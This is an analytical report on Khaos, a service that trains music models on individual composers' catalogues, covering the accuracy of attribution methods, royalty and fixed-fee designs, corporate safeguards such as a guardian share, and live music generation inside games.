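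The published test closest to Khaos's is in *TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026). Yu and Liu fine-tuned three text-to-music models on tiny sets of clips, such as three clips by one musician, so they knew exactly which music each model had just learned from. They then generated new music and checked whether a similarity search could find the source clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. The full benchmark contains 648 fine-tuned models and 95,456 outputs.

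The search's top ten results included 31% of the source clips when each set had three clips, and 21% when each had six. For sets by a single musician, which most resemble a composer's catalogue, the figure fell from 35% to 21%. Yu and Liu think that a model trained on more clips produces more varied music, which makes its sources harder to find. Sources could be even harder to find in a catalogue of 20 tracks.

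Instruments were easier to trace than melodies (47% versus 24% before the comparison of clip numbers). This is awkward for a scheme that pays composers, because their main contribution is often the melody.

The share of sources that searches found also varied by model, from 49% for Stable Audio Open to 21% for Mustango and 14% for AudioLDM2. Yu and Liu suggest that Stable Audio Open's outputs stay closer to the clips it learned from, possibly because it memorises them. If so, music that copies its sources more closely is easier to trace, and Khaos's 87p could come partly from models that overfit. The company could rule this out by reporting how closely its test outputs resembled their sources.

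### Recording what went into the model

If the software logs a recording as an input, nobody has to estimate whether the model used it. Morreale and colleagues consider after-the-fact estimates too uncertain to support payments, and propose logging the inputs during generation instead.

Kim and colleagues built MixAudio on this principle, and it accepts recordings but not text. A record of the inputs could still be misleading if the inputs didn't affect the output, so they tested the model by swapping them. When they replaced the reference recording, the output's similarity in timbre to the new reference rose from 0.63 to 0.89. Unrelated recordings score about 0.66 on this scale and matching ones about 0.92. When they replaced the surrounding mix, the output's correlation in harmony with the new mix rose from 0.00 to 0.21, about the level of a genuine match.

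In the same test, ACE-Step 1.5 followed the timbre of a new reference almost as well, but the correlation between its output's harmony and a new mix's reached only 0.06. A log of ACE-Step's inputs would correctly list what the user had supplied, but someone using it to assign credit for the harmony could name the wrong person.

Input records would suit some of the work Green describes. A request to make a cue 90 seconds longer starts from a known track, so Khaos can log that track without estimating anything. But a text request for "slow, tense cello" includes no recording to log. Input records also leave out the tracks used to train the model. The model may have learned to generate cello entirely from the cellist's recordings, but she would earn nothing under this method unless someone chose one of her tracks as a reference.

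A model can also copy a training track that nobody supplied. Kim and colleagues looked for such copying by searching the training data for close matches to 994 stems that MixAudio had generated. They used four search tools, including their own musicDNA, which recognises different versions of the same composition. Three of the researchers then listened to the 171 stems that at least one tool had flagged.

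The researchers confirmed 32 copies. In 31 of these, the training data contained a duplicate of the recording supplied as the reference, so the correct rights holder was already listed in the input record. The remaining stem copied a recording that was not listed there. When the researchers generated the stem again with the same inputs and different random seeds, the copy appeared all eight times, but it never appeared without the surrounding mix.

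musicDNA flagged 29 of the 32 copies, and another version-matching tool, CLEWS, flagged 22. CLAP, a general-purpose encoder, found only one. But musicDNA also flagged 30 stems that were not copies, so about half of its warnings were false. The audit left out drums, bass and vocals, and nobody listened to stems that all four tools had passed, so the true number of copies could be higher.

If half the warnings were false, that would be a serious problem for a large service but not for one composer. Khaos could search the composer's 20 tracks every time her model produced something, and she could listen to the few outputs it flagged. She might well recognise a racing theme she had already sold to another studio, and could then stop the cue before it reached the client.

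### Comparing these results with Khaos's

Khaos's 87p and TRAK's 0.318 measure different things, and guessing would produce very different scores in each test. The two numbers therefore don't show that Khaos's method is nearly three times as good.

| Result | What the number measures | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Khaos: 87p to 90p of £1 | The share of the money placed on the correct track | 5p, if there are 20 tracks |
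| Han and colleagues, *ARIA*: 0.318 for TRAK | The correlation between predicted and actual results of retraining | 0 |
| Yu and Liu: 0.31 with three clips | The share of source clips in the top ten, among 228,000 others | About 0.00004 |
| Kim and colleagues: 0.91 for musicDNA | The share of confirmed copies that the tool flagged | About 0.35, for the same number of flags |

A method could assign 88p to the main source every time and still have a poor linear datamodeling score, because that score also depends on how the method ranks the other 19 tracks. TRAK might do well on Khaos's test, because choosing one track out of 20 is much easier than scoring 5,000 segments of piano music, many of which probably have almost no measurable effect on a given output.

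Yu and Liu searched a far larger collection than a composer's catalogue, so their 31% doesn't make Khaos's result implausible. But their test was more lenient in one respect, because it counted any of the three clips in the right set as correct, while Khaos has to determine which one shaped the output most. musicDNA's 0.91 applies only to copies, and most of what a composer sells should not be a copy.

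Khaos could make its result comparable by running TRAK and a plain similarity search on its own test outputs, and by calculating a linear datamodeling score for its method on a few real catalogues. This would take about a week of computing on one graphics card for each catalogue of 20 tracks. Some of the catalogues should have recurring themes, because leaving out one track at a time is most likely to fail on those.

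## How the money is divided and who controls the company

When a client pays £100 to use a composer's model in the Listening Space, Khaos takes at most £10. The limit is permanently £5 for its founding cohort. The composer gets the rest. Khaos also promises to pay the writers and performers on the source tracks, presumably out of the composer's share.

If Khaos divides the £90 by attribution scores, and the scores are as accurate as they were in Khaos's own tests, £78.30 to £81 will reach the people behind the correct track. The other £9 to £11.70 will go to the people behind the wrong ones. Real requests may be harder to trace than the test requests, in which case more of the money will go to the wrong people.

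### Who loses when the scores are wrong

The composer loses much less from these errors than her collaborators do, because she has a share in every track in her model. Suppose the cellist has agreed to a 20% share of whatever track 4 earns, and the composer made all the other tracks alone. If track 4 alone shaped a cue, the cellist should get £18 of the £90. If only £78.30 goes to track 4, the cellist gets £15.66, and the other £2.34 goes to the composer through her solo tracks.

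The cellist gets some of this back when the method wrongly credits track 4 with a little of the money from cues based on the solo tracks. Over many sales, her gains and losses should roughly cancel out if the errors are random and clients draw on all the tracks about equally, but she will be underpaid if the method consistently underrates cello recordings.

A composer with no collaborators gets the whole £90 whichever track shaped the cue, so she doesn't need attribution to get paid. On a service trained on thousands of artists, every attribution error gives one artist money that should have gone to another.

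The agreement between the composer and her collaborators probably matters more than the accuracy of the scores. Suppose the co-writer of the battle cue gets half of the money for the composition, and the session violinist gets 10% of the money for the recording. They and the composer still have to decide how to split the £90 between the composition and the recording.

| Share of the £90 that goes to the composition | Composer | Co-writer | Violinist |
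|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £63.00 | £22.50 | £4.50 |
| 80% | £52.20 | £36.00 | £1.80 |

Changing that one percentage cuts the violinist's payment by more than half. Boucher does not say whether Khaos or the musicians set these shares.

He gives no prices either, and does not say whether the 10% is taken before or after tax and card fees, which can be larger than Khaos's share. If a fan's £100 includes VAT at 20%, only £83.33 is left to divide, and 90% of that is £75. On a £1 purchase, a card fee of 20p would be twice Khaos's maximum cut. It is also unclear whether a studio that pays £100 for a cue owes more if its game sells a million copies.

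### Turning scores into payments

Deng and colleagues have designed a royalty system that would pay more when an output earns more. They call it Generative Content ID, after YouTube's Content ID, which recognises music in people's videos and passes the advertising revenue to the rights holders. A generated piece usually contains no recording to recognise, so they propose using each training track's estimated influence instead. In simplified form, track i earns

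R(i) = Σ s(i, y) V(y),

where V(y) is the revenue from output y, s(i, y) is the track's share of the credit for that output, and Σ means adding up over all the outputs. V(y) can include later income from streams or licences. Under this design, a cellist whose track shaped a hit game's theme would keep earning from it.

The design can also work when a client uses only part of an output. Deng and colleagues show that, for a model that writes music one note at a time, a track's influence on a passage is the sum of its influences on the passage's notes. If a studio keeps only eight bars, the platform can therefore divide the money based on those bars alone. The proof does not cover models that remove noise from a whole piece at once, such as Stable Audio 3.

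Deng and colleagues test three rules for converting influence scores into shares of the money. Each rule pays only the K highest-scoring tracks. The first pays them equally, and the second pays them in proportion to their scores. The third uses only their rank, so the second-ranked track gets half as much as the first, and the third-ranked track gets a third as much as the first.

Here is what happens to £90 if the three highest scores are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

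| Rule | Track 4 (0.30) | Track 11 (0.10) | Track 9 (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top track only (K = 1) | £90.00 | £0 | £0 |
| Top three, equally | £30.00 | £30.00 | £30.00 |
| Top three, in proportion to score | £60.00 | £20.00 | £10.00 |
| Top three, by rank | £49.09 | £24.55 | £16.36 |

Track 4 can earn anywhere between £30 and £90 with the same scores, so a platform could have excellent attribution and still pay people in a way they consider unfair.

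Deng and colleagues simulated these rules with 500 outputs from a model trained on 28,000 pieces of pop music in note form. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every piece earns the same and close to 1 when a few earn nearly everything. When the top pieces were paid equally, the coefficient fell from 0.983 with only the top piece paid to 0.262 with the top 500 paid. They conclude that a platform can adjust the rule to make earnings more concentrated or more equal.

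Much of this inequality comes from the size of the simulation, though. When each of 500 outputs earns money for only one piece, at least 27,500 of the 28,000 pieces earn nothing. Choosing the paid pieces at random would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.98 for K = 1 and 0.19 for K = 500, fairly close to the reported figures. The simulation also measures inequality between pieces of music rather than between musicians, so it shows little about how unequal musicians' incomes would be.

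Their results on accuracy are more useful. On the pop music, scores from LoGra, the better of their two influence methods, had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the results of retraining, while three measures of musical similarity had correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. LoGra's correlation on classical piano was 0.35. When the researchers removed pieces that had high influence scores but didn't sound like the output, the retrained model became less likely to produce that output than after random removals. A platform that paid by resemblance would pay the musicians behind those pieces little or nothing.

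### When a fixed fee is better than a royalty

Deng and colleagues took a correlation of 0.41 as evidence that royalties based on influence are feasible. Four of them later reached a much less encouraging conclusion in a paper with Zhang and colleagues on how accurate the influence scores must be before a royalty is worth paying.

In their model, a platform licenses catalogues from many creators. Each creator's catalogue is separate from the others and goes in whole or not at all, and both sides know how accurate the attribution is. The platform pays each creator

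f + ρâπ,

where f is a fixed fee, ρ is the royalty rate, â is the measured contribution of the creator's catalogue and π is the platform's revenue. Creators dislike unpredictable income, so each one values a contract at

U = f + ρE(âπ) − (α/2)ρ²Var(âπ).

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much the payment fluctuates. A higher α means the creator minds the fluctuations more.

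A platform that cares only about profit should always set ρ to zero in this model. Any royalty makes the creator's income less certain, and the platform has to raise the fixed fee to compensate her. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second aim, that payments should follow what each catalogue really contributes. They choose ρ to maximise

ρCov(âπ, aπ) − (α/2)ρ²Var(âπ),

where a is the true contribution and Cov measures how closely two quantities move together. The first term rewards payments that follow contributions and the second penalises risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives

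ρ* = I/α, with I = Cov(â, a)/Var(â),

limited to values between 0 and 1. They call I the informativeness of the score. It is 0 if the score is pure noise and 1 if it is perfect.

The loss from inaccurate scores, compared with perfect ones, is

L = Var(âπ)(1 − I)²/(2α).

Because of the square, early improvements reduce the loss the most. If the variance stays the same, raising I from 0 to 0.1 removes 19% of the loss, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 removes only 3%.

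To measure I, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an earlier Stability AI model, on the catalogues of 22 artists. They retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time, and compared the effects on 200 outputs with the scores from two attribution methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK. At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores accurate enough for a royalty to be better than a fixed fee. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that generates notes, no catalogue did. This experiment used the same type of model and source of pop music as the study by Deng and colleagues.

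For the typical artist in the audio test, the signal in the scores was about a twentieth as strong as the noise. At α = 2, the formula gives that artist a royalty rate of about 2.4%. If signal and noise were equally strong, the rate would be 25%.

EKFAC and D-TRAK ranked the artists about equally well, but the sizes of the two methods' scores differed by a factor of roughly 1,000. Some artists had a positive contribution under one method and a negative one under the other. These differences don't show up in studies that report only rank correlations, but they matter a lot when scores are converted into payments.

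These results don't mean that Khaos should pay composers a fixed fee. The 2.4% is not comparable with Khaos's 90%, because Zhang and colleagues centre their scores on zero. Their royalty therefore adds to the fee after a good month and subtracts from it after a bad one. They also study payments to artists who share one model, while a Khaos composer receives the money from her own model whatever the scores are.

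The results apply better to her collaborators. Suppose the cellist played on five of the 20 tracks and has a 10% share in each. If Khaos pays by attribution, she might get £9 from one £90 sale and nothing from the next three. The composer could instead give her 2.5% of everything the model earns, or £2.25 from each £90 sale. If her tracks account for a quarter of the revenue, she earns the same on average with less risk, and nobody has to estimate influence.

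Zhang and colleagues do not consider this kind of contract, because in their model any payment that grows with revenue also depends on the score. It may be the best option for a catalogue of 20 or 30 tracks. But it would underpay a cellist whose playing turns out to be the main reason clients buy, and she might reasonably prefer payment based on the scores, despite the risk.

The collaborators must also trust whoever calculates the scores. Zhang and colleagues show that creators who report their own scores can gain by altering them, and that no contract of this form prevents it. A composer who calculated the scores for their own model would have an obvious temptation to move credit from shared tracks to solo ones. Khaos should therefore calculate the scores itself, even if the model runs on the composer's computer.

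### What the payment is for

Even a perfect influence score would measure something that copyright mostly doesn't protect. In *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) points out that courts disregard the chord progressions and general style that musicians share, so a track could get an influence score of 4% or much more for Billy Joel without infringing any copyright. He thinks the industry may be building a system to pay for things that the law lets anyone use for free, which makes it unclear what the money is for.

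McBrearty's own reply is that people can agree by contract to pay for almost anything. YouTube's Content ID already moves a lot of money without anyone treating a match as proof of infringement.

His objection is weaker against Khaos than against the large services, because Khaos asks for permission first. The cellist can refuse to let the composer train on her recording, so the payment is for her consent, and she can ask for any amount. But this also means there is no particular reason to base the payment on influence, since a flat percentage or £200 in advance would buy the same consent.

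The objection does hold for studios. McBrearty worries that some clients will treat a receipt for attribution payments as legal clearance, and a phrase like "consent and a paper trail" could easily encourage that.

Some people in the business doubt that percentages make sense. Unchained Music's *Music Industry News* (2026) reports that Sanchez of Udio called them "a fantasy" because a model forms an abstract understanding of music rather than assembling samples. Udio has a commercial interest in this view, but he is partly right. Retraining a model without a track can show what changes, however abstract the model's methods are. But these effects don't have to add up to 100%, so people have to agree on a convention for using them to divide the money.

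*Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), by the law firm Venable, argues that attribution need only be "fit-for-purpose" and that an agreed convention is enough. It notes that collecting societies already divide money using samples and negotiated rules. This is a fair point, but the comparison makes attribution seem more reliable than it is. When a society samples radio broadcasts, a larger sample gives a better estimate of what was actually played. If an attribution method consistently favours timbre over melody, processing more sales won't correct the bias.

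Venable also argues that one-off buyouts cannot remain the default for AI music and that creators need a share of growing revenue. Zhang and colleagues' results favour fixed fees as long as the scores are this noisy. A flat share of a model's revenue would meet both concerns, because payments would grow with sales and wouldn't depend on the scores.

### How Khaos earns its own income

Khaos's share is capped at 10%, so it will earn very little unless composers sell a lot. If the founding cohort is the 200 or so early-access composers, and each sells £1,000 of music a year, Khaos will earn at most £10,000 a year from them at the 5% rate. To pay one salary of £50,000 at that rate, it would need £1 million in sales, or £5,000 per composer.

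The branded sites for labels, publishers and production music libraries are therefore likely to be important. Khaos charges a fixed fee for each one, but Boucher does not give the amount or say whether it covers running the site as well as building it. Fixed fees are easier to predict than a share of sales, and one large library might be worth more to Khaos than the whole founding cohort.

The fee does not show how a library will pay its composers. If the library counts as the owner of the model, it could receive 90% of the revenue and pass on only what its old contracts require. Boucher does not report whether the 90% minimum or the requirement for everyone's written consent applies to these sites. Attribution would also matter much more there, because a wrong score would shift money from one composer to another. Such a site would resemble the 22-artist experiment, in which fixed fees nearly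 always did better.

A cap on Khaos's share of sales might not limit its other fees. Depending on how the cap is worded, the company could later charge composers a monthly hosting fee while still taking only 10% of their sales.

### Changing the articles of association

Khaos has put the 10% cap in its articles of association, the rules that govern a British company. Anyone can read them for free at Companies House, the official register. A cap in the articles is a stronger commitment than a promise on a website, but shareholders can change it.

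Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can normally amend the articles by a special resolution, which needs at least 75% of the votes. If Green, who has funded Khaos himself, holds that many votes, he could raise the cap to 30% alone unless something else in the articles prevents it.

The Act lets a company entrench an article, so that changing it takes more than a special resolution. For example, the articles could require the foundation's written consent to any change in the cap. All the shareholders acting together can still amend an entrenched article, so entrenchment would give composers hardly any protection if Green were the only shareholder. A guardian share makes the foundation a shareholder too, so Green could not reach unanimity without the foundation's agreement.

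A company's articles are a contract with its shareholders, and a composer who uses the Workshop is not a shareholder, so she generally couldn't sue Khaos for breaking its articles if it took 15%. She would need the same cap in her own contract with Khaos, without a clause letting Khaos change the terms on 30 days' notice.

### What a guardian share can stop

A guardian share, often called a golden share, lets its holder veto decisions listed in the company's articles. It usually carries no right to profits. If the share forms a class of its own, the other shareholders normally can't remove its rights without the holder's consent.

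The power of a veto share depends on which decisions its holder can block. The coffee company Cafédirect has one of the broadest vetoes. Cafédirect says its Guardian Share Company can overrule any decision, by shareholders or anyone else, that "could derail our good work". The chocolate maker Tony's Chocolonely introduced a golden share in June 2023 whose holder can block legal changes to the company's mission.

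The only veto Boucher reports at Khaos is over a sale of the company. If the foundation has no other veto, it could stop Green from selling to Suno but not from raising the cap. It also might not be able to stop Khaos from issuing new shares to an investor, who could take control by buying enough of them, even if no existing shareholder sold anything. A good guardian share for composers would cover raising the cap, issuing new shares, and changing the no-resale rule.

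### Selling the assets instead of the company

Instead of buying Khaos's shares, a buyer could buy the Workshop software, the brand and the contracts with composers, leaving the foundation to guard an empty company. "Any sale of the company" would therefore need to cover a sale of most of its assets, and preferably an exclusive licence of the software as well.

Even then, the foundation would have to act quickly. The Companies Act protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith, even when the directors exceed their powers under the articles. Once a sale to such a buyer has gone through, the foundation may be able to sue the directors but not recover the software. It therefore needs early notice of any sale and enough money to go to court.

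Cafédirect's guardians could face the same difficulty. Selling its coffee brands could damage its promises to farmers as much as selling its shares. The guardians' power over "any decision" is broad enough to cover both, but they too would have to hear about the sale before it happened.

### What happens in an insolvency

When a British company goes into administration, the administrators take over from the directors and act for the creditors as a whole. They can generally sell the company's assets without asking the shareholders, and a golden share does not usually prevent this. If Cafédirect became insolvent, its guardians would lose most of their power at the time a sale was most likely.

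Traidcraft, one of the four organisations that founded Cafédirect, is an example of how such a sale can happen. It had promoted fair trade for four decades but was losing money. Two administrators took charge on 31 January 2023 (The Gazette, *Appointment of Administrators*, 2023) and began looking for a buyer (Begbies Traynor, *Buyer sought for Traidcraft*, 2023).

Eddisons' *Traidcraft Public Limited Company* advertised parts of Traidcraft's business, including its trading accounts and a range of about 800 products. The administrators' agents also auctioned its bulk sugar, coffee, palm oil and chocolate. Khaos could learn from one condition in Eddisons' *Bulk Fair Trade Sugar, Coffee, Palm Oil and Chocolate* (2023), which let buyers use the stock's fair trade accreditation only if they were accredited too.

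That condition survived the insolvency because it didn't depend on Traidcraft's own promises. Composers can protect themselves in a similar way. If the cellist's consent form allows only this composer to use the recordings, and only through Khaos, an administrator can't sell a buyer permission to do anything else with them. If the composer's contract makes clear that Khaos only stores the model for her, the administrator has a much weaker case for selling it as company property.

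A bare promise from Khaos would be worth far less. If the company broke it, the composer would have a claim for damages against a company that couldn't pay its debts. If Khaos had also collected money from clients and not yet passed it on, and kept it in its ordinary bank account, she would probably have to share it with the other unsecured creditors and receive only a fraction. Khaos could prevent this by holding composers' money on trust in a separate account, and a composer should ask whether it does.

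The low cap makes this a real possibility, because taking less from each sale leaves Khaos more dependent on branded sites or Green's savings to stay in business.

### Who controls the foundation

Trustees who can veto a sale can also approve one. If those who opposed a sale one year retired, their replacements could approve it the next year without breaking any rule.

Cafédirect's *Our Manifesto for the future of coffee* (2025) calls the Guardian Share Company "an independent group". But its chair also sits on Cafédirect's board, and two of its other three members represent Cafédirect's largest shareholders, Oikocredit and Oxfam. The fourth represents farmers who own shares. These people may be excellent guardians, and Oxfam helped to found Cafédirect, but three of the four come from the board or the large shareholders whose decisions they might have to block.

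Organisations linked to a company can also separate from it over time. Transform Trade, a charity that grew out of Traidcraft, told Life and Work that it had been "completely separate" from the company since 2018 (*Reforms Call After Fairtrade Pioneer Enters Administration*, 2023). A foundation that Khaos sets up today could have different priorities, or no money, by the time a buyer appears.

The foundation's legal form affects how easily its purposes can be changed. A charity in England and Wales needs the Charity Commission's permission to change them, while the members of an ordinary non-profit company may be able to do so by a 75% vote. Khaos could reserve seats for composers and session players, as Cafédirect does for farmers, and require their agreement to any sale. Boucher does not name the trustees or say who appoints them. If Green can appoint and remove them, he controls the foundation's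 veto in practice.

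## Generating a composer's music inside a running game

Green's longer-term idea is a model that generates music on the player's machine during play. Nobody could listen to a cue before it went into the game, as they can in every use of Khaos described so far. Green told Boucher that an AI model is "effectively an advanced interactive music system". But game music already responds to the player, and a live model would have to improve on a method that works well.

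### How game music adapts now

A composer usually delivers an adaptive score in pieces. With layering, she records the drums, strings and brass as separate tracks of the same length and tempo. The game plays them together and turns up the drums when enemies come close. With resequencing, she writes sections for exploring, fighting and escaping, and the game switches between them at the next bar so that the change sounds deliberate. At 120 beats a minute, a four-beat bar lasts two seconds, so the fight music may start up to two seconds late. Composers often fill the delay with a stinger, a short burst of music that can start immediately.

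Audio middleware such as Wwise or FMOD stores these rules. The game sends it an event, such as "fight started", or a value, such as a threat level of 70 out of 100, and the middleware selects the files to play and sets their timing and volume. In CRYENGINE's *Meet the Team*, Florian Füsslin, then audio director of *Hunt: Showdown*, says his team at Crytek would create a trigger in the game engine, connect it to an event in the middleware, and test it with a placeholder sound before making the final one. A live model could use the same events, which may be why Green is talking to middleware companies.

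Composers already divide their game scores into small pieces. Martin Stig Andersen built the in-round music for the zombie shooter *Back 4 Blood* from short segments and layers that the game stitches together, according to Sound Effect's *Back 4 Blood Game Audio and Game Music*. Winks (2023), in *The Sound Of Arctic Awakening*, considers changing a piece's melody, harmony or instrumentation during play instead of switching between two pieces. A live model could go further by generating variations that nobody has recorded, so a player who stays in one area for a long time would no longer hear the same loop.

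A studio might not want this in a game like *Hunt: Showdown*. Its theme plays on the title screen, but most cues during a match are sounds, such as startled crows or broken glass, that reveal where somebody is. In PlayStation Blog's *Battle royale meets supernatural horror in Crytek’s Hunt* (2020), Füsslin said that every sound in a match has a real source and that silence can be tenser than a firefight. A low drone generated at the wrong moment could hide an opponent's footsteps or make a player think a monster was nearby.

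The music can still be closely connected to play. Dominik Zingler wrote the event song "Light the Shadows" at the exact tempo of a running hunter's footsteps, hoping the steps would remind players of the song, but he told NME he didn't think it had worked out.

### Why a fast model can still respond too slowly

A live model has to meet two speed requirements. Its throughput must be at least one second of music per second of computing, or the music will stop. Its delay, the time between an event in the game and a change the player can hear, must be low. *Live Music Models* (2025), the paper that introduced Google's Magenta RealTime, requires both, along with continuous output.

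AMD (2026) reports that ACE-Step 1.5, which musicians can fine-tune at home, generates music at about 1.8 times playback speed on a Ryzen AI Max+ chip and about four times playback speed on a Radeon AI PRO R9700 workstation card. Both are fast enough to supply continuous music. But a 30-second block takes about 17 seconds to generate on the first and 7.5 seconds on the second, so battle music generated in response to a sudden attack could start after the player's character has died.

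The delay is longer if the game lets each block finish before starting the next. If a block lasts c seconds and takes p seconds to compute, the player hears a change between p and p + c seconds after the event that triggers it, depending on when the event happens. On the workstation card, the delay is 7.5 to 37.5 seconds. Modrzejewski and colleagues make the same distinction for live accompaniment, where a system can keep up with playback but still respond too late.

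A game could avoid much of this delay by preparing music in advance. While the player explores, the model could generate a battle cue, and the middleware could start it at the next bar when an attack comes. The workstation card generates four seconds of music per second, one of which is needed for the music already playing, so it could prepare a 30-second battle cue in ten seconds. The laptop chip would need about 38 seconds. These times assume that the game isn't using the same processor for anything else.

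ACE-Step can also respond much faster with different software. In *DEMON*, Fosdick (2026) rebuilt it for live performance on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card with 32 GB of memory. His system keeps several versions of the same minute of music in progress, each at a different stage of noise removal. Every pass through the network advances all of them, and the system turns only the next few seconds of the latest finished version into sound. A new prompt starts to take effect after 470 to 650 milliseconds, and some other controls after about 43 milliseconds. Swapping LoRA adapters takes about 1.2 seconds, so a game could switch from one composer's sound to another's when the player enters a new area.

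### Models that stream in short chunks

Streaming models generate a short chunk, play it, and use the recent music as context for the next one. Shorter chunks let the game change its instructions more often.

| Model | Chunk length | Delay | Size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magenta RealTime (2025) | 2 seconds | About 3 seconds | 760 or 220 million weights | Powerful graphics card or Google's TPU chip |
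| Lyria RealTime (2025) | 2 seconds | At least 2 seconds | Undisclosed | Google's servers |
| Live Music Diffusion Model (2026) | Under 1 second in the version for live instruments | Under 1 second | 340 million weights | Gaming laptop |
| Magenta RealTime 2 (2026) | 40 milliseconds | About 0.2 seconds | 2.4 billion or 230 million weights | MacBook |

Magenta, a music research team at Google, released the second version of its model in June 2026. The larger size needs at least an M3 Pro or M2 Max MacBook to run live, while the smaller one runs live on any MacBook with an Apple chip. A delay of 0.2 seconds is short enough for nearly any change in a score, since changes in existing scores are often delayed longer than that, until the next bar.

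However, these delays only cover the time until the music begins to change. A model given ten seconds of calm strings tends to continue them. Novack, Brade and colleagues found in *Live Music Diffusion Models* (2026) that their models followed the preceding music more than the text prompt. To get a clear transition, they had to discard most of the model's memory of the earlier music and strengthen the effect of the prompt. A game could do this when an attack begins, but the new music might then have little connection with the old.

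Limited memory also makes it hard to bring back themes. Google DeepMind's *Model Card for Magenta RealTime 2* (2026) lists an effective context of 20 seconds, so the model cannot draw on a melody it played an hour earlier, at the start of a level. Game composers often want a villain's theme to return after that long.

Long sessions are also difficult because a streaming model builds on its own output, so small errors accumulate. Novack and colleagues reduced this by training their model on longer stretches of its own music, but they tested it for only two minutes at a time. Starting from a real recording also helped. One measure of how far the output was from real music fell from 35.9 to 29.0. A game could therefore restart the model from one of the composer's recordings whenever the player enters a new area.

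Their work is probably the closest match to Green's idea. They turned an open model, Stable Audio Open Small, into a streaming one using less than eight hours of computing on a graphics card. They also fine-tuned a version on humpback whale songs for a cellist, who learned to shape its responses with her pitch and volume, then performed with it in public. This suggests a live model can take on a narrow, distinctive sound, though whale calls are much simpler than a game score. The researchers say their models are still lower in quality than large services such as Suno.

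Composers may have to wait to fine-tune Magenta RealTime 2. The team promised support for this when it released the model in June, but had not yet provided it. The first version can be customised, but it has the longer delay. Google trained the second version on about 71,000 hours of stock music, so a composer's fine-tuned version would raise the same questions about consent as one built on any other base model.

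### Sharing the machine with the game

Most published generation speeds were measured on machines that were not also running a demanding game. A game at 60 frames per second has less than 17 milliseconds to draw each frame, and players notice when a frame is late.

Fosdick's system keeps the graphics card busy almost continuously, but a game wouldn't need to update its music that often. Generating a new version of a minute of music takes eight passes of about 13 milliseconds each, plus 7 milliseconds to turn three seconds of it into sound. Doing this once a second would use about 11% of an RTX 5090's time. That average load might be acceptable, but a single pass takes nearly as long as drawing a frame, and most players have slower cards.

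Memory could be a bigger constraint. At two bytes per weight, the larger Magenta RealTime 2 model's weights alone take up 4.8 GB, more than half the memory of an 8 GB graphics card. The smaller model's weights take up about 0.5 GB. Novack and colleagues say that the first Magenta RealTime needed more than 40 GB, far more than its weights would occupy, so efficient software matters as much as the size of the model.

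The fast MacBook version also relies on software for Apple's chips. A studio releasing a game on Windows and consoles would need another version for each platform, and would have to make sure the weakest supported machine could run it.

RAVE, the autoencoder that changes one instrument's sound into another's, is a much smaller model that could do part of the job. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, it can generate audio 20 times faster than real time on a laptop's main processor. Middleware could play an ordinary adaptive melody on a simple synthesiser, and RAVE could turn it into something like the composer's cello. The graphics card would be free for the game, and the composer would still have written every note. This seems a more realistic first product than a model that composes everything, although it wouldn't provide the endless variation that makes Green's idea attractive.

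### What the composer can control

The simplest approach is for the composer to write a prompt for each situation and let the game blend them. At a threat level of zero, the model might receive only "sparse cello, slow", and at 100 only "fast strings, heavy drums". According to Fosdick, Lyria RealTime also has direct controls for tempo, brightness, density, key and individual instruments. A game could connect these to the values it already sends to its middleware.

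Text prompts leave the melody to the model. Magenta RealTime 2 gives the composer more control because it accepts notes as well as text. She could write the villain's theme as a MIDI file, which lists notes without recording their sound, and have the model perform it in a style that depends on the fight. She can forbid all other pitches or leave some of them open so that the model can add harmonies. She can also specify the notes and let the model decide when to play them. The game would supply the theme each time, which would solve the problem of the model's 20-second memory.

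She has less control over rhythm. Magenta found that the response time made it impractical to trigger individual drum hits, and users can only switch the drums off or leave them to the model. So a game could not reliably place a drum hit on each of a hunter's footsteps, though a composer can still match the tempo of a steady run, as Zingler did.

Fosdick's system can also start from an existing recording. A control sets how closely the output follows the original, and its setting can change over the course of the piece. The composer could keep the first 20 seconds of her cue close to her recording and let the model depart further from it if the player stays in the area.

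Some scores would still be poor candidates for live generation. For *South of Midnight*, Compulsion Games wanted songs with lyrics that followed the player's actions, location and story, according to Xbox Wire's *‘Singing With the Player’* (2025). A model that generates mostly instrumental music can't replace a songwriter who knows how the story continues.

### Testing music that nobody has heard

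A conventional score has a limited number of combinations. Eight sections, each with four layers that can be on or off, make 128 combinations before counting transitions, and a tester can listen to all 128 in an afternoon or two. With a live model, every player may hear something different.

The studio can still test a large sample. If testers hear no serious fault in 300 hours of generated music, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that faults occur less than once per 100 hours, provided that the sample resembles real play. But over a million hours of play, that result would still be consistent with nearly 10,000 faults. The studio could accept clumsy harmonies at that rate, but not recognisable copies of a theme that the composer sold exclusively to another studio.

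A studio must also test the version that players will receive. When Novack and colleagues gave their model to musicians, it drifted towards generic electronic dance music even with prompts such as "disco" or "rock and roll". Players would notice that drift in a game set in 1890s Louisiana. The team's earlier tests had not shown the problem. The team suspects it came from the software used to convert the model for a laptop, and a studio would need a similar conversion for each platform.

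During play, the software could catch some faults by measuring loudness and comparing each passage with the composer's training tracks, and then fade to a recorded cue. But a model with a 0.2-second delay leaves little time for these checks, and a copied melody may become recognisable only after several notes have played. Generating a few seconds ahead would make checking easier but slow the music's response to the player.

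For many games, generating the variations before release would be better. A composer could make 200 versions of her exploration music with her model, reject the bad ones, finish the rest and load them into the middleware. Players would hear much more variety than a single loop provides, and the studio would know exactly what was in the game. Live generation is worth the extra trouble mainly when the music must respond to combinations of events that nobody can prepare for.

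### What Steam requires

Steam, Valve's store for PC games, allows music generated during play. Valve's *Content Survey*, which developers complete before release, separates content made with AI tools during development (pre-generated) from content made with AI tools while the game runs (live-generated). Neither may contain illegal or infringing material. For live-generated content, developers must also describe the guardrails that prevent illegal output.

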